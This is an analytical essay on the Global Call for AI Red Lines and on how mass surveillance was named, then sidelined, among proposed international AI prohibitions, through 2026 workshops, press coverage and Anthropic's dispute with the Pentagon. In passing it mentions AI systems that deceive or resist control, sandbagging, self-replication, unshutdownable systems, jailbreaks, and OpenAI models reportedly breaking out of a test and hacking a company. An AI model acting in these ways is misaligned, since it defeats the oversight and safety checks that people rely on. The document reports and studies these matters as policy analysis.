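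A week after the speech, Türk wrote an open letter to governments and AI developers. He warned that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" that would affect generations to come, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). Here a rights official was arguing from permanence, but about AI in general. The account of the letter in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) lists privacy among the rights under threat, along with life, food, health and security, but does not mention surveillance. Türk asked governments to make companies report serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do, and require human rights checks. He also welcomed Amodei's proposal that companies allow enough time for safeguards as they develop more powerful systems.

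The letter and the speech show that Türk, a leading human rights official, had adopted AI safety advocates' fear of losing control of AI. But he also wrote that people should judge AI's risks primarily by its impact on human rights. His statements do not show that human rights organisations in general had adopted this fear, and Global Partners Digital had asked for red lines two months earlier without appealing to existential risk. Mary Robinson, one of Türk's predecessors, had already supported the declaration from The Elders, which also treated mass surveillance separately from its warnings of catastrophe.

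## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Robinson had also signed the September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included both AI safety advocates and human rights advocates. Its organisers named mass surveillance as a possible red line, along with self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. But they did so only in a Q&A on the campaign's website, not in the text that people signed.

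### From Paris to New York

The campaign grew out of disappointment with the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025. Su Cizem, then working with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), recalls in Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem* that her colleagues thought the summit had pushed safety aside. They drafted a statement asking the next summit, in India, to return to safety, and prominent people began to sign it. The team then wondered whether it could ask for something bigger and, after a couple of months of discussion, chose red lines, which had ranked near the top in a survey of what the public and civil society groups wanted from the summits.

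Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, says some of his team expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit, but the work took seven months. CeSIA organised the campaign with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. On 22 September Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who also signed the Rome appeal, announced the call at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

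The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest a more modest timetable, in which by that date states could begin work on a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers could launch talks on a treaty.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines justifies its 2026 deadline by arguing that dangers that once seemed speculative are arriving. It cites studies of biological misuse, AI systems that deceive people or resist control, rapid progress in coding, and a forecast that AI would probably be able to copy itself across the internet by 2027. None of this evidence concerns surveillance, which police forces could already carry out with existing systems.

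### Who signed

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 it had over 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark are on the list, as is Hendrycks, whose writing had linked surveillance to lock-in. Other signatories are better known for their work on power and rights. Besides Robinson, they include Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and political harms; Thibaut Bruttin of Reporters Without Borders; and Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

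The signatory organisations lean further towards AI safety and include the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and Conjecture. The list does not include ARTICLE 19, Amnesty International, European Digital Rights or Access Now, which had spent years campaigning against biometric surveillance. They may have disagreed with the call or may not have been asked to sign. The rights advocates in this coalition were mostly prominent individuals and smaller groups.

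The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, all of whom had taken part in the scientists' dialogues or written with people who had. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and the AI company Z.ai signed as organisations. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Taiwan AI Labs also signed. A text that Beijing research institutes and a Taiwanese official could both sign had to leave out a good deal, though surveillance is only one of many subjects it leaves out.

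Several people from AI companies also signed, among them a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer, but the companies' chief executives, including Amodei, did not. The campaign's organisers proposed a ban on mass surveillance four months before Amodei published his own proposal for one.

### What the signatories endorsed

The signed text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines has four paragraphs. The first lists risks that AI could make worse as it surpasses human abilities: engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of individuals including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". The second warns that people will find it harder to keep meaningful control of AI systems. The third calls for an international agreement, and the fourth sets the deadline.

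The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not mention surveillance, though it could come under human rights violations or, less naturally, manipulation. The text contains no specific red lines. It does not mention self-replication either, and it refers to biological weapons only through pandemics.

The signatories asked that red lines "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks". This could be read as an indirect endorsement of a surveillance ban, since UNESCO's recommendation against mass surveillance is one such framework and the organisers cite it elsewhere on the site. Segerie made that reading less likely when he told a critic that the phrase referred notably to the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. In the same sentence of the signed text, the signatories also asked that "all advanced AI providers" answer to shared thresholds, a demand that fits AI developers better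 than government ministries that conduct surveillance.

At launch, the Call's questions and answers listed eight examples of red lines, four on uses of AI and four on AI behaviours. The uses were AI control of nuclear launches, autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance (as a single item), and AI that pretends to be human. The behaviours were uncontrolled cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement, and systems that nobody can shut down. The list gives mass surveillance the same standing as the two benchmark dangers.

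| Text | Mass surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed call | Not named | Only as "engineered pandemics" | Not named |
| Press release | Not named | Only as "engineered pandemics" | Not named |
| Questions and answers | Example of a forbidden use | Example of a forbidden behaviour | Example of a forbidden behaviour |

The organisers say that they endorse no specific red line and that they may not speak for every signatory. Both disclaimers apply to all eight examples. Segerie weakened the second when he wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the answers make it "pretty clear what people are signing on for". If he was right, Yao and Xue Lan accepted a ban on mass surveillance as a plausible candidate for a red line when they signed.

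The disclaimer is the better guide to what signatories endorsed. The form on the website asks people to endorse the call, and some signatories had reservations even about that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, signed although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and took a different view of what present models are doing. Given those reservations, it would be odd to treat his signature as support for an example elsewhere on the site.

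The answers show what the organisers were willing to propose. According to the LessWrong post announcing the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Arthur Grimonpont drafted the first version, and Niki Iliadis, Cizem and Tereza Zoumpalova revised it. Iliadis worked for The Future Society, and Cizem came to the project through CeSIA, a centre dedicated to preventing major AI risks. So people who work on AI safety chose to list surveillance alongside biological weapons without a human rights organisation having to insist on it.

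In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, his running thread on LessWrong, Segerie explained why the organisers left all eight examples out of the signed text. He wrote that naming a specific red line would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". The core team was also unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He argued that the exact wording should be negotiated. These reasons apply equally to surveillance, weapons and replication, so leaving surveillance out of the signed text is not evidence that the organisers thought it less important.

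### How the press reported it

Journalists and broadcasters mentioned the call about 300 times, by Segerie's count, and many readers probably knew it only through this coverage. AFP correctly attributed the surveillance example to "those behind the campaign" and reported only that it could be a red line. But it described red lines only as bans on uses, and its examples did not include self-replication or help with weapons of mass destruction. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, ran the same report, including the sentence on surveillance.

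Other reporters treated the two texts as one. In *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, Jackson (2025) wrote on the technology site eWeek that the signatories were calling for global rules, such as a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. She also said the letter included a suggested route to a treaty, which comes from the organisers' answers. Anyone who relied on her article would conclude that more than 200 people had asked for a surveillance ban.

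Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* was more careful, and mocked the campaign for offering examples while leaving the choice of red lines to governments. It also pointed out, as the other reports did not, that the United States might not accept a red line on domestic surveillance, because American intelligence officials were reportedly already annoyed that some AI companies would not let their tools be used for it.

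*Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, an article in the specialist newsletter Transformer, correctly reported that the statement does not specify any red lines. As examples of possible red lines, it listed replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (a system hiding its abilities from testers), all from the 2024 Beijing statement. Transformer's readers could therefore have thought the campaign was against AI that escapes control, while AFP's readers could have thought it was against surveillance and killer robots.

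The campaign's material also circulated in ways that made its support look broader. In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, the data scientist Gabriel Wang distinguishes the call from its examples, which include surveillance. But he credits OECD analysts with the view that red lines can build public trust. He was probably referring to an article that The Future Society published on the OECD's AI policy blog to support the campaign. That article carries a notice that its opinions are not the OECD's.

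Even Segerie, the lead organiser, attributed to the signatories a specific red line that their text does not mention. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, he wrote in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, had "always been a clear red line". He said this was why the signatories had urged governments to act by the end of 2026. Segerie illustrated the call with an AI safety example from the answers, just as Jackson had used surveillance.

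### Agreement as the reason

The only reason the organisers give for their example on surveillance is a note in brackets, "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". They do not describe what mass surveillance does to people or suggest that it could keep a government in power.

The Global Call treats its other examples in much the same way. It cites an agreement between the United States and China for nuclear weapons, a consensus among Chinese and American scientists for self-replication, and a set of guidelines from 2018 for the shutdown rule. It introduces the whole list as boundaries that could "command broad international consensus". Items were included based on whether enough people had already accepted them, which may not match how much harm they could do. The list does not explain why self-replication is dangerous either, so the fact that it does not mention permanence is less significant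 than it would be in an essay on surveillance.

Elsewhere, though, the organisers explain why they fear losing control of AI. This fear has its own paragraph in the signed text and is much of their argument for the deadline. They never give a similar explanation for surveillance, whether based on rights or on lock-in.

The UNESCO recommendation is not binding, which weakens it as a precedent despite the support of 193 member states. Inter Press Service pointed out that those states include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Such a government's vote for the sentence does not show that it would accept the inspectors and penalties that the signatories of the Global Call want.

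If the Call's mass surveillance example draws on UNESCO's reasoning, it draws on the human rights argument. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* traces the prohibitions in UNESCO's recommendation to Michelle Bachelet, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who in 2019 urged a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms.

The organisers' general case for red lines also applies poorly to mass surveillance. They argue that rival governments can agree on red lines because all of them want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders, such as an engineered pandemic. Domestic surveillance need not cross any border, and the government that carries it out may gain from it.

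### "Potentially irreversible harms"

On a more generous reading, the organisers did have permanence in mind. They write that the primary purpose of red lines is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms", and they give mass surveillance as an example of a red line. This suggests they think mass surveillance could do irreversible harm, and the most obvious such harm is a regime that nobody can remove.

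Other remarks by people in the campaign support this. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Segerie announcing the call as a way to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks". Ressa's comment for the launch mentions human rights violations just before "irreversible, borderless threats". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) makes the firmest statement. It says that some AI applications, capabilities and behaviours are unacceptable because they pose "large-scale, irreversible societal harms", and that the organisation helped launch the call for this reason. "Applications" would include surveillance, and an irreversible harm to a society is close to what writers on lock-in describe.

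The organisers described what red lines are for in general, then gave examples chosen because many governments or experts had accepted them. An example's place on the list therefore doesn't show that the organisers thought it threatened permanent harm. The list also includes AI that deceives people into thinking they are talking to a human, and the organisers are unlikely to have meant that a customer service chatbot posing as a person threatens permanent harm.

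"Irreversible" can also describe harms as different as a death and the publication of someone's medical records. The lock-in argument depends on a much stronger claim, that a political order would persist because its opponents could never organise against it. The campaign's published material does not connect that claim to surveillance. The Future Society's article on the OECD blog ties irreversibility specifically to the "irreversible loss of human control" over AI.

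In her interview, Cizem comes closest to a theory of permanence when she describes crossing a red line as a "point of no return", but the example under discussion was AI systems that encourage self-harm. She also distinguishes risks that countries may handle differently, depending on their human rights laws, from risks that inherently cross borders, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. She does not say where mass surveillance belongs, but it seems to fit the first group better.

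The Global Call's general language about irreversible harm is compatible with the lock-in argument, and a signatory such as Hendrycks may well have read it that way, but the Call does not make that argument. Its organisers named surveillance and gave it equal standing with weapons and replication, but the only reason they gave was an existing agreement.

### Extinction and human control

The organisers' best-documented argument over wording was about extinction rather than mass surveillance. When they announced the call on LessWrong, a commenter was disappointed that it did not mention extinction. Segerie replied that the team had hesitated a lot before leaving the word out, but that including it would have prevented most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and the team wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible.

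The Global Call for AI Red Lines refers instead to the loss of "meaningful human control", which early signatories and advisers had said policymakers would find more concrete. Segerie also considered this loss of control the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction, so a coalition that agreed to prevent it would be working against extinction whether or not its members believed in that danger.

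This reasoning does not apply to permanent tyranny. In the scenario that Amodei and others fear, AI systems remain under the rulers' control. A government that can switch off its surveillance system but never chooses to has not lost control of it. By making loss of control the common ground, the organisers included people who fear extinction without naming extinction, but they did not do the same for people who fear lock-in.

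The discussion under the announcement covers extinction, how fast AI might advance, the weak verification in the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a ban on self-replication would outlaw harmless software, and why superintelligence was missing from the examples. No commenter mentions surveillance. One joked that a superintelligence that turned the whole planet into paperclips would certainly count as "a systematic human rights violation", the phrase in the signed text that most plausibly covers surveillance.

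Another commenter did raise permanence, imagining AI systems quietly taking over research while people stayed prosperous and complacent, until humanity had a tiny share of the universe's resources and no prospect of changing this "even on cosmic timescales". In this lock-in scenario, machines hold power. The commenter did not consider a human regime that used machines to make its own power permanent.

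Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticised the campaign at greater length in autumn 2025. He had read through the website waiting for someone to name a red line. When Segerie pointed him to the examples, he quoted the list, which included surveillance, and complained that they sounded like "generic targets for AI regulation". He had already objected to a focus on autonomous weapons because he thought they had very little to do with catastrophic or existential risk. He did not make that objection to surveillance, but he did not argue that it was a catastrophic risk either.

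Segerie answered with some stricter red lines. One would prohibit AI systems that a panel of experts thought had a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. He took others from OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement and cyberattacks, and one from the Rome appeal. He chose the clause on superintelligence from the appeal's eleven principles and left out the one on "unwarranted mass surveillance".

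These comments come from one forum, and a few dozen people interested in debating AI takeover do not represent everyone who works on AI safety. But the organisers had raised surveillance with the audience most likely to know the lock-in argument, and nobody there discussed it.

### Designing surveillance out of AI

The Future Society's article on the OECD blog, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, discusses surveillance more than the call or its answers do. It defines red lines as boundaries that protect the "survival, security, and liberty of humankind", and liberty is at least an indirect reason to include surveillance. Surveillance is also its first example of both kinds of red line: people must not use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, and developers must build AI systems that cannot conduct public surveillance at all.

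The second demand is far stricter. An agent would have to refuse to track the neighbours' movements or watch the street for security, even for a user with a legitimate purpose. The design must also withstand jailbreaks, prompts that trick a system into ignoring its safeguards. If developers could achieve this, a ban on surveillance would no longer depend on the goodwill of the system's owner.

The article includes a test for whether a red line is precise enough. It says regulators should find a definitely acceptable case and a definitely unacceptable one, then narrow the grey area between them. The article applies the test to power-seeking, which proves hard to define, and suggests that self-replication would be easier, but it does not apply the test to surveillance.

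Counting cars at a junction is presumably acceptable, but following one woman from camera to camera across a city is not. Other uses fall between these two, such as a doorbell that recognises the postman, glasses that tell a blind person who is approaching, and a driverless car that has to track every pedestrian near it. Regulators could settle many of these cases with detailed rules, but the flat ban on monitoring public streets for security would rule out even an ordinary shop camera with AI software.

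Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum had avoided this problem in March 2025 by forbidding only "unauthorized and improper" monitoring. That wording permits the doorbell camera, but it fails one of their own tests for a good red line, that it should apply consistently in every country, because a court in one country may permit monitoring that is a crime in another. The qualifier also exempts surveillance that a government has authorised, though removing it would forbid much monitoring that people want.

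A system also cannot easily detect when it is being used for mass surveillance. A security ministry could ask one model to transcribe recordings, another to summarise them and a third to sort the summaries by attitude to the government. Each request might look like ordinary call-centre work. A model can often recognise a recipe for a pathogen from its content, because the recipe is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The danger of a transcript depends instead on whose conversation it records, how the ministry obtained it and how many millions of others the ministry has.

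The article concedes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within even a well-defined red line, because the models are too opaque and users keep finding new jailbreaks. It argues that developers should then redesign their systems, as the builder of a nuclear plant would have to. Segerie made a similar comparison when he defended thresholds to Habryka. He said that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set an acceptable chance of catastrophe, perhaps one in 10,000 a year, and hold everyone to it.

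The nuclear comparison works for accidents because operators and regulators both want to prevent a meltdown. Mass surveillance, however, is something governments choose to carry out, and the organisers would rely on national governments to license AI systems, audit them and punish violations. They would also have an international body check compliance, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. But a state that trained its own model for its security services could leave out the safeguard.

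A narrower version looks workable as a rule for consumer products. A developer can train an assistant to refuse to identify strangers in photographs, stop an agent from switching on a webcam without permission, and test whether both safeguards hold. This would protect people from stalkers and nosy neighbours, but would do little against state surveillance.

Anthropic's own red line on surveillance, as McGill University (2026) summarises it, took the simpler form of a limit on use. The company had to refuse to supply a model for reading intercepted messages, but it did not have to build one that was incapable of reading them. Such a refusal works for as long as the government needs a supplier and cannot find a more willing one.

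## What happened to the surveillance example after the Global Call

The organisers of the Global Call had left the wording of any red line to later talks between scientists and diplomats. By their own count, they held six workshops over the next six months, starting in New York in October 2025, followed by London, Singapore, New Delhi and France. In London, participants proposed a more precise red line on surveillance than the campaign's own. The campaign's 2026 summary of the workshops left surveillance out, although the original example stayed on its website. Over the same months, the US government cut off an AI company that refused to drop its own limit on surveillance.

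### The Athens Roundtable

The London workshop took place on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference that The Future Society organises. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from national AI safety institutes, leading AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO. The organisers asked them which AI risks should never be allowed, and how governments could define and enforce red lines against those risks.

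The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts participants' answers into seven domains: manipulation and children's safety; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; AI control of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons; and human rights and justice. Participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them, and The Future Society's staff analysed anonymised transcripts using a software platform. The proposals "gathered notable support" but do not represent a consensus, and the division into seven domains is partly the organisers' own.

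Surveillance belongs to the human rights domain. Under the proposed red line, nobody may use AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. The ban also covers reusing public surveillance equipment, so a city could not use its traffic cameras to monitor members of an opposition party.

The London red line is narrower than the campaign's example because it leaves out mass surveillance that does not choose its targets by their politics, such as a police force recording every street conversation to catch drug dealers. It is also wider, because it would prohibit secret police from using AI to follow a single opposition leader.

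Another proposal from participants would close part of the gap by rejecting "intent-based justifications" for collecting data on whole populations, so a good purpose would not excuse the collection. They thought such justifications made it too easy for AI providers and their customers to ignore people's rights over their own data.

The participants defended the surveillance red line with the rights argument. They warned that predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public spaces threaten due process and freedom of thought, expression and association by letting the authorities target individuals precisely and "suppress dissent under the guise of public safety". The proposal would ban the kind of surveillance that matters most to the lock-in argument, because a ruler who fears a revolt or a plot most needs to know people's political loyalties. But the participants did not suggest that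 suppressing dissent could keep a government in power permanently. In explaining the individual domains, The Future Society warns of "irreversible physical and systemic catastrophe" from AI control of power grids, water systems and financial markets, but does not use such language about surveillance.

At this workshop, surveillance had at least the same standing as the two benchmark dangers. Help with weapons of mass destruction had its own domain and its own proposed ban. Autonomous replication appeared as an unacceptable risk under loss of control but had no separate red line. The closest proposals would make copying harder by denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services.

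The participants had fewer ideas about how to enforce the surveillance ban. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, several of them wanted to use court cases to extend the existing treaties to AI. The human rights domain has no recommendations of its own, and neither do cyberattacks or autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, the participants suggested applying UN human rights treaties to AI in a similar way, and named the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

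They also doubted how far human rights red lines could reach in a world with non-democratic states and little capacity for enforcement. They said national lawmakers may add loopholes even when governments agree on a rule. Some participants similarly feared that non-democratic states would block or weaken an agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But autonomous weapons stayed on the campaign's later list, so this doubt alone cannot explain why surveillance disappeared from it.

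### From seven domains to six

By 30 July 2026, the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines carried a summary of all six workshops, including the Athens Roundtable. The summary reports that "the same six risk domains" came up independently at each workshop, and presents this as a sign of possible agreement on what is unacceptable.

| Athens Roundtable, December 2025 | Campaign's summary, July 2026 |
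|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Two domains: mass manipulation, and children's safety |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | AI help with these weapons |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | Not listed |
| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | Lethal autonomous weapons |
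| Human rights and justice, including political surveillance | Not listed |

The organisers split the domain covering children's safety and manipulation in two, as an annex to the Athens report had already done. They also dropped critical infrastructure and human rights, but their summary otherwise matches that annex.

The claim can be literally true. A list of what came up at every workshop would leave out surveillance if even one workshop did not discuss it. Surveillance might have come up at five workshops out of six, or only in London. The list also dropped critical infrastructure, which supports this explanation because the organisers had no obvious reason to avoid that subject.

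The word "independently" is harder to accept. The organisers of the campaign also ran or helped to run these events, and the Athens discussions drew directly on the Global Call. AI Safety Connect, which co-hosted the day of events in New Delhi that included the February workshop, advertised it as building on the Global Call and gave it the same title as the Athens report. Participants who have just read a campaign's list of red lines are likely to return to the items on it, so the absence of surveillance, which was on the Global Call's list, is more significant.

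The summary does not indicate that a domain is missing. It describes a convergence among experts in which the only harms to people's rights concern children and the manipulation of what people believe. Some weeks earlier, GPD had also claimed broad agreement on red lines, among governments, technologists, civil society and faith leaders. Its examples were biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Only manipulation clearly appears in both accounts. Each organisation was probably describing agreement among the people it usually works with.

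### Changes to the examples on the website

The campaign kept surveillance in a different part of the same web page. The organisers' September 2025 announcement of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave eight examples of possible red lines, and by July 2026 there were ten. The new ones prohibit AI that generates child sexual abuse material or interacts with minors in hidden or manipulative ways, and the use of AI with superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations.

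The organisers also expanded their cyberattack example. At launch it prohibited the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The later version adds three cases that the ban must at least cover: tools that let novices steal login details on a huge scale through deception, attacks on well-defended infrastructure carried out from start to finish by an AI, and AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

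The surveillance example did not change, and its only support is still the vote of UNESCO's members. The examples on weapons of mass destruction and self-replication also stayed the same, so surveillance kept its equal standing with them on this list.

The additions on children and persuasion came at least partly from London. The website repeats the Athens report's demand for child-rights impact assessments and its point that harms to children are cumulative, and it also takes the phrase "superhuman persuasion" from that report. The organisers did not use the London red line on surveillance, which is in the same report and lists the grounds on which nobody may monitor people. Including those grounds would have given the undefined phrase "mass surveillance" some content.

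The campaign's organisers seem more likely to have neglected the surveillance example than to have rejected it. They kept it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had decided that including surveillance was a mistake. They spent their effort on the domains they thought could attract agreement, and surveillance was not one of them. The examples on nuclear command and on AI that poses as a human were not developed either.

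The organisers added one new mention of surveillance, in an answer about whether international red lines are possible. They cite Anthropic's refusal to remove restrictions on "mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons" from a US defence contract. In the same answer, they say that many actors see an urgent need to "reduce power concentration", but they do not connect this to surveillance.

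### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was worth up to $200 million. The company supplied its AI model, Claude, on condition that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). It gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

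Press summaries sometimes oversimplify the disagreement. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but the Pentagon's spokesman publicly denied this. He said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and wanted only to use the model for all lawful purposes without asking a supplier's permission.

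Amodei argued that the law leaves a large gap in its limits on mass surveillance of Americans. Without that gap, the clause would have made little difference to either the Pentagon or Anthropic. In a public statement on 26 February, he pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. The Pentagon could therefore promise to stay within the law and still do much of what Anthropic wanted to forbid.

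Anthropic refused to drop its objections to the contract terms. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the American company a supply chain risk. This label lets the department exclude a supplier from military work on security grounds. American officials had previously associated such risks mainly with companies linked to foreign adversaries.

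According to the campaign's website, more than a thousand employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting it, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their own employers to accept what Anthropic had refused, and was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. They asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

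OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the agreement respected the same two limits, but critics objected that the terms still relied on existing law. A few days later, the company added explicit wording against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The letter may have contributed to that change, though OpenAI also faced public criticism.

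Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California struck down the supply chain designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

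On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result and upheld the Pentagon's designation, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the label and that Anthropic was considering its options. This case was separate from the one Judge Lin decided. Anthropic had brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, one of which sends challenges directly to the Washington court. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the outcome as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon because it left the company shut out of military contracts.

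Judge Lin decided whether officials had punished a company for criticising them, and the Washington court decided whether the Pentagon had sufficient grounds for its label. Neither case was about whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. A complete victory for Anthropic would have protected a supplier's freedom to refuse, but the Pentagon could still have bought similar technology from another company. The contract clause bound one customer of one company, whereas the prohibition proposed in the Global Call would bind every government.

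### What the company and the employees argued

Amodei gave different reasons for Anthropic's two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and a new kind of threat to fundamental liberties. He gave the example of combining purchased records, which worried him because AI would do it well.

His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's most capable AI systems are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that they would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

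The limit on surveillance is therefore the more durable of the two, because it rests on an argument from liberty, which becomes stronger as models become able to watch more people more closely. An argument from unreliability weakens as the technology improves, which is why some campaigners against facial recognition avoid arguing from its mistakes. Only the surveillance clause fits the strict definition of a red line as a permanent prohibition.

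Neither reason was the lock-in argument, which Amodei had set out at length a month earlier in "The Adolescence of Technology". In the dispute with the Pentagon he kept the prohibition but justified it differently. He may have thought that American officials and the public would find civil liberties more persuasive, or that it would be reckless to suggest during a negotiation that the customer might become a permanent dictatorship. Someone who read only his statement would have no reason to think that he ranked surveillance with human extinction.

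The employees gave even less of a reason. Their letter takes for granted that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing are wrong, and focuses on how the companies can avoid being played off against one another. It does not discuss privacy, the accuracy of AI systems or the survival of regimes. The letter is good evidence that people who build AI see surveillance as a line their employers should not cross, but it gives little indication of their reasons. Some signatories may have feared permanent tyranny, others may have cared about privacy, and others may simply have disliked how the government was treating a competitor.

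Anthropic's limit also protects only Americans. Amodei said he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the company could help an American agency monitor people abroad. UNESCO's sentence, on which the campaign bases its example, has no such exception. Someone who regards mass surveillance as a violation of universal rights would object to this difference. Someone worried about lock-in might mind it less, because a government secures its position mainly by watching its own citizens.

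The organisers of the Global Call present the case as evidence that international red lines are achievable. A leading company was indeed willing to lose a large contract over surveillance, and many of its competitors' employees approved. But the United States, a UNESCO member state, rejected an enforceable limit on surveillance when it refused to let a supplier hold it to a narrower limit than the one in the Recommendation. Less than three months earlier, experts in London had worried about non-democratic states.

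### The deadline at the end of 2026

The signatories of the Global Call wanted international red lines in operation by the end of 2026. By 5 December, governments had not agreed on any. They are also not known to have taken either of the smaller steps the organisers had proposed for the end of 2026, a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching treaty talks.

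The first opportunity was the AI summit in New Delhi in February, where the organisers had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended. The final declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, on subjects such as wider access to AI resources. CeSIA, the campaign's lead organiser, summed up the declaration in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The same issue covered the ultimatum to Anthropic.

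The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6–7 July. The organisers had wanted it to produce an outcome document with clear and verifiable red lines. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a pledge on children's safety, a fund, a network for building countries' AI skills, and an initiative on environmental transparency. A new UN scientific panel also published a preliminary report with evidence of human rights violations and the erosion of democratic institutions. The article does not mention any agreement on red lines in Geneva, although Rotenberg had signed the Global Call.

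In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. This is the closest governments have come to the "coalition of the willing" that the organisers had imagined. Testing addresses what a model can do, but it would not stop a government from using an approved model to monitor its citizens.

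On 22 September, exactly a year after the Global Call's launch, world leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

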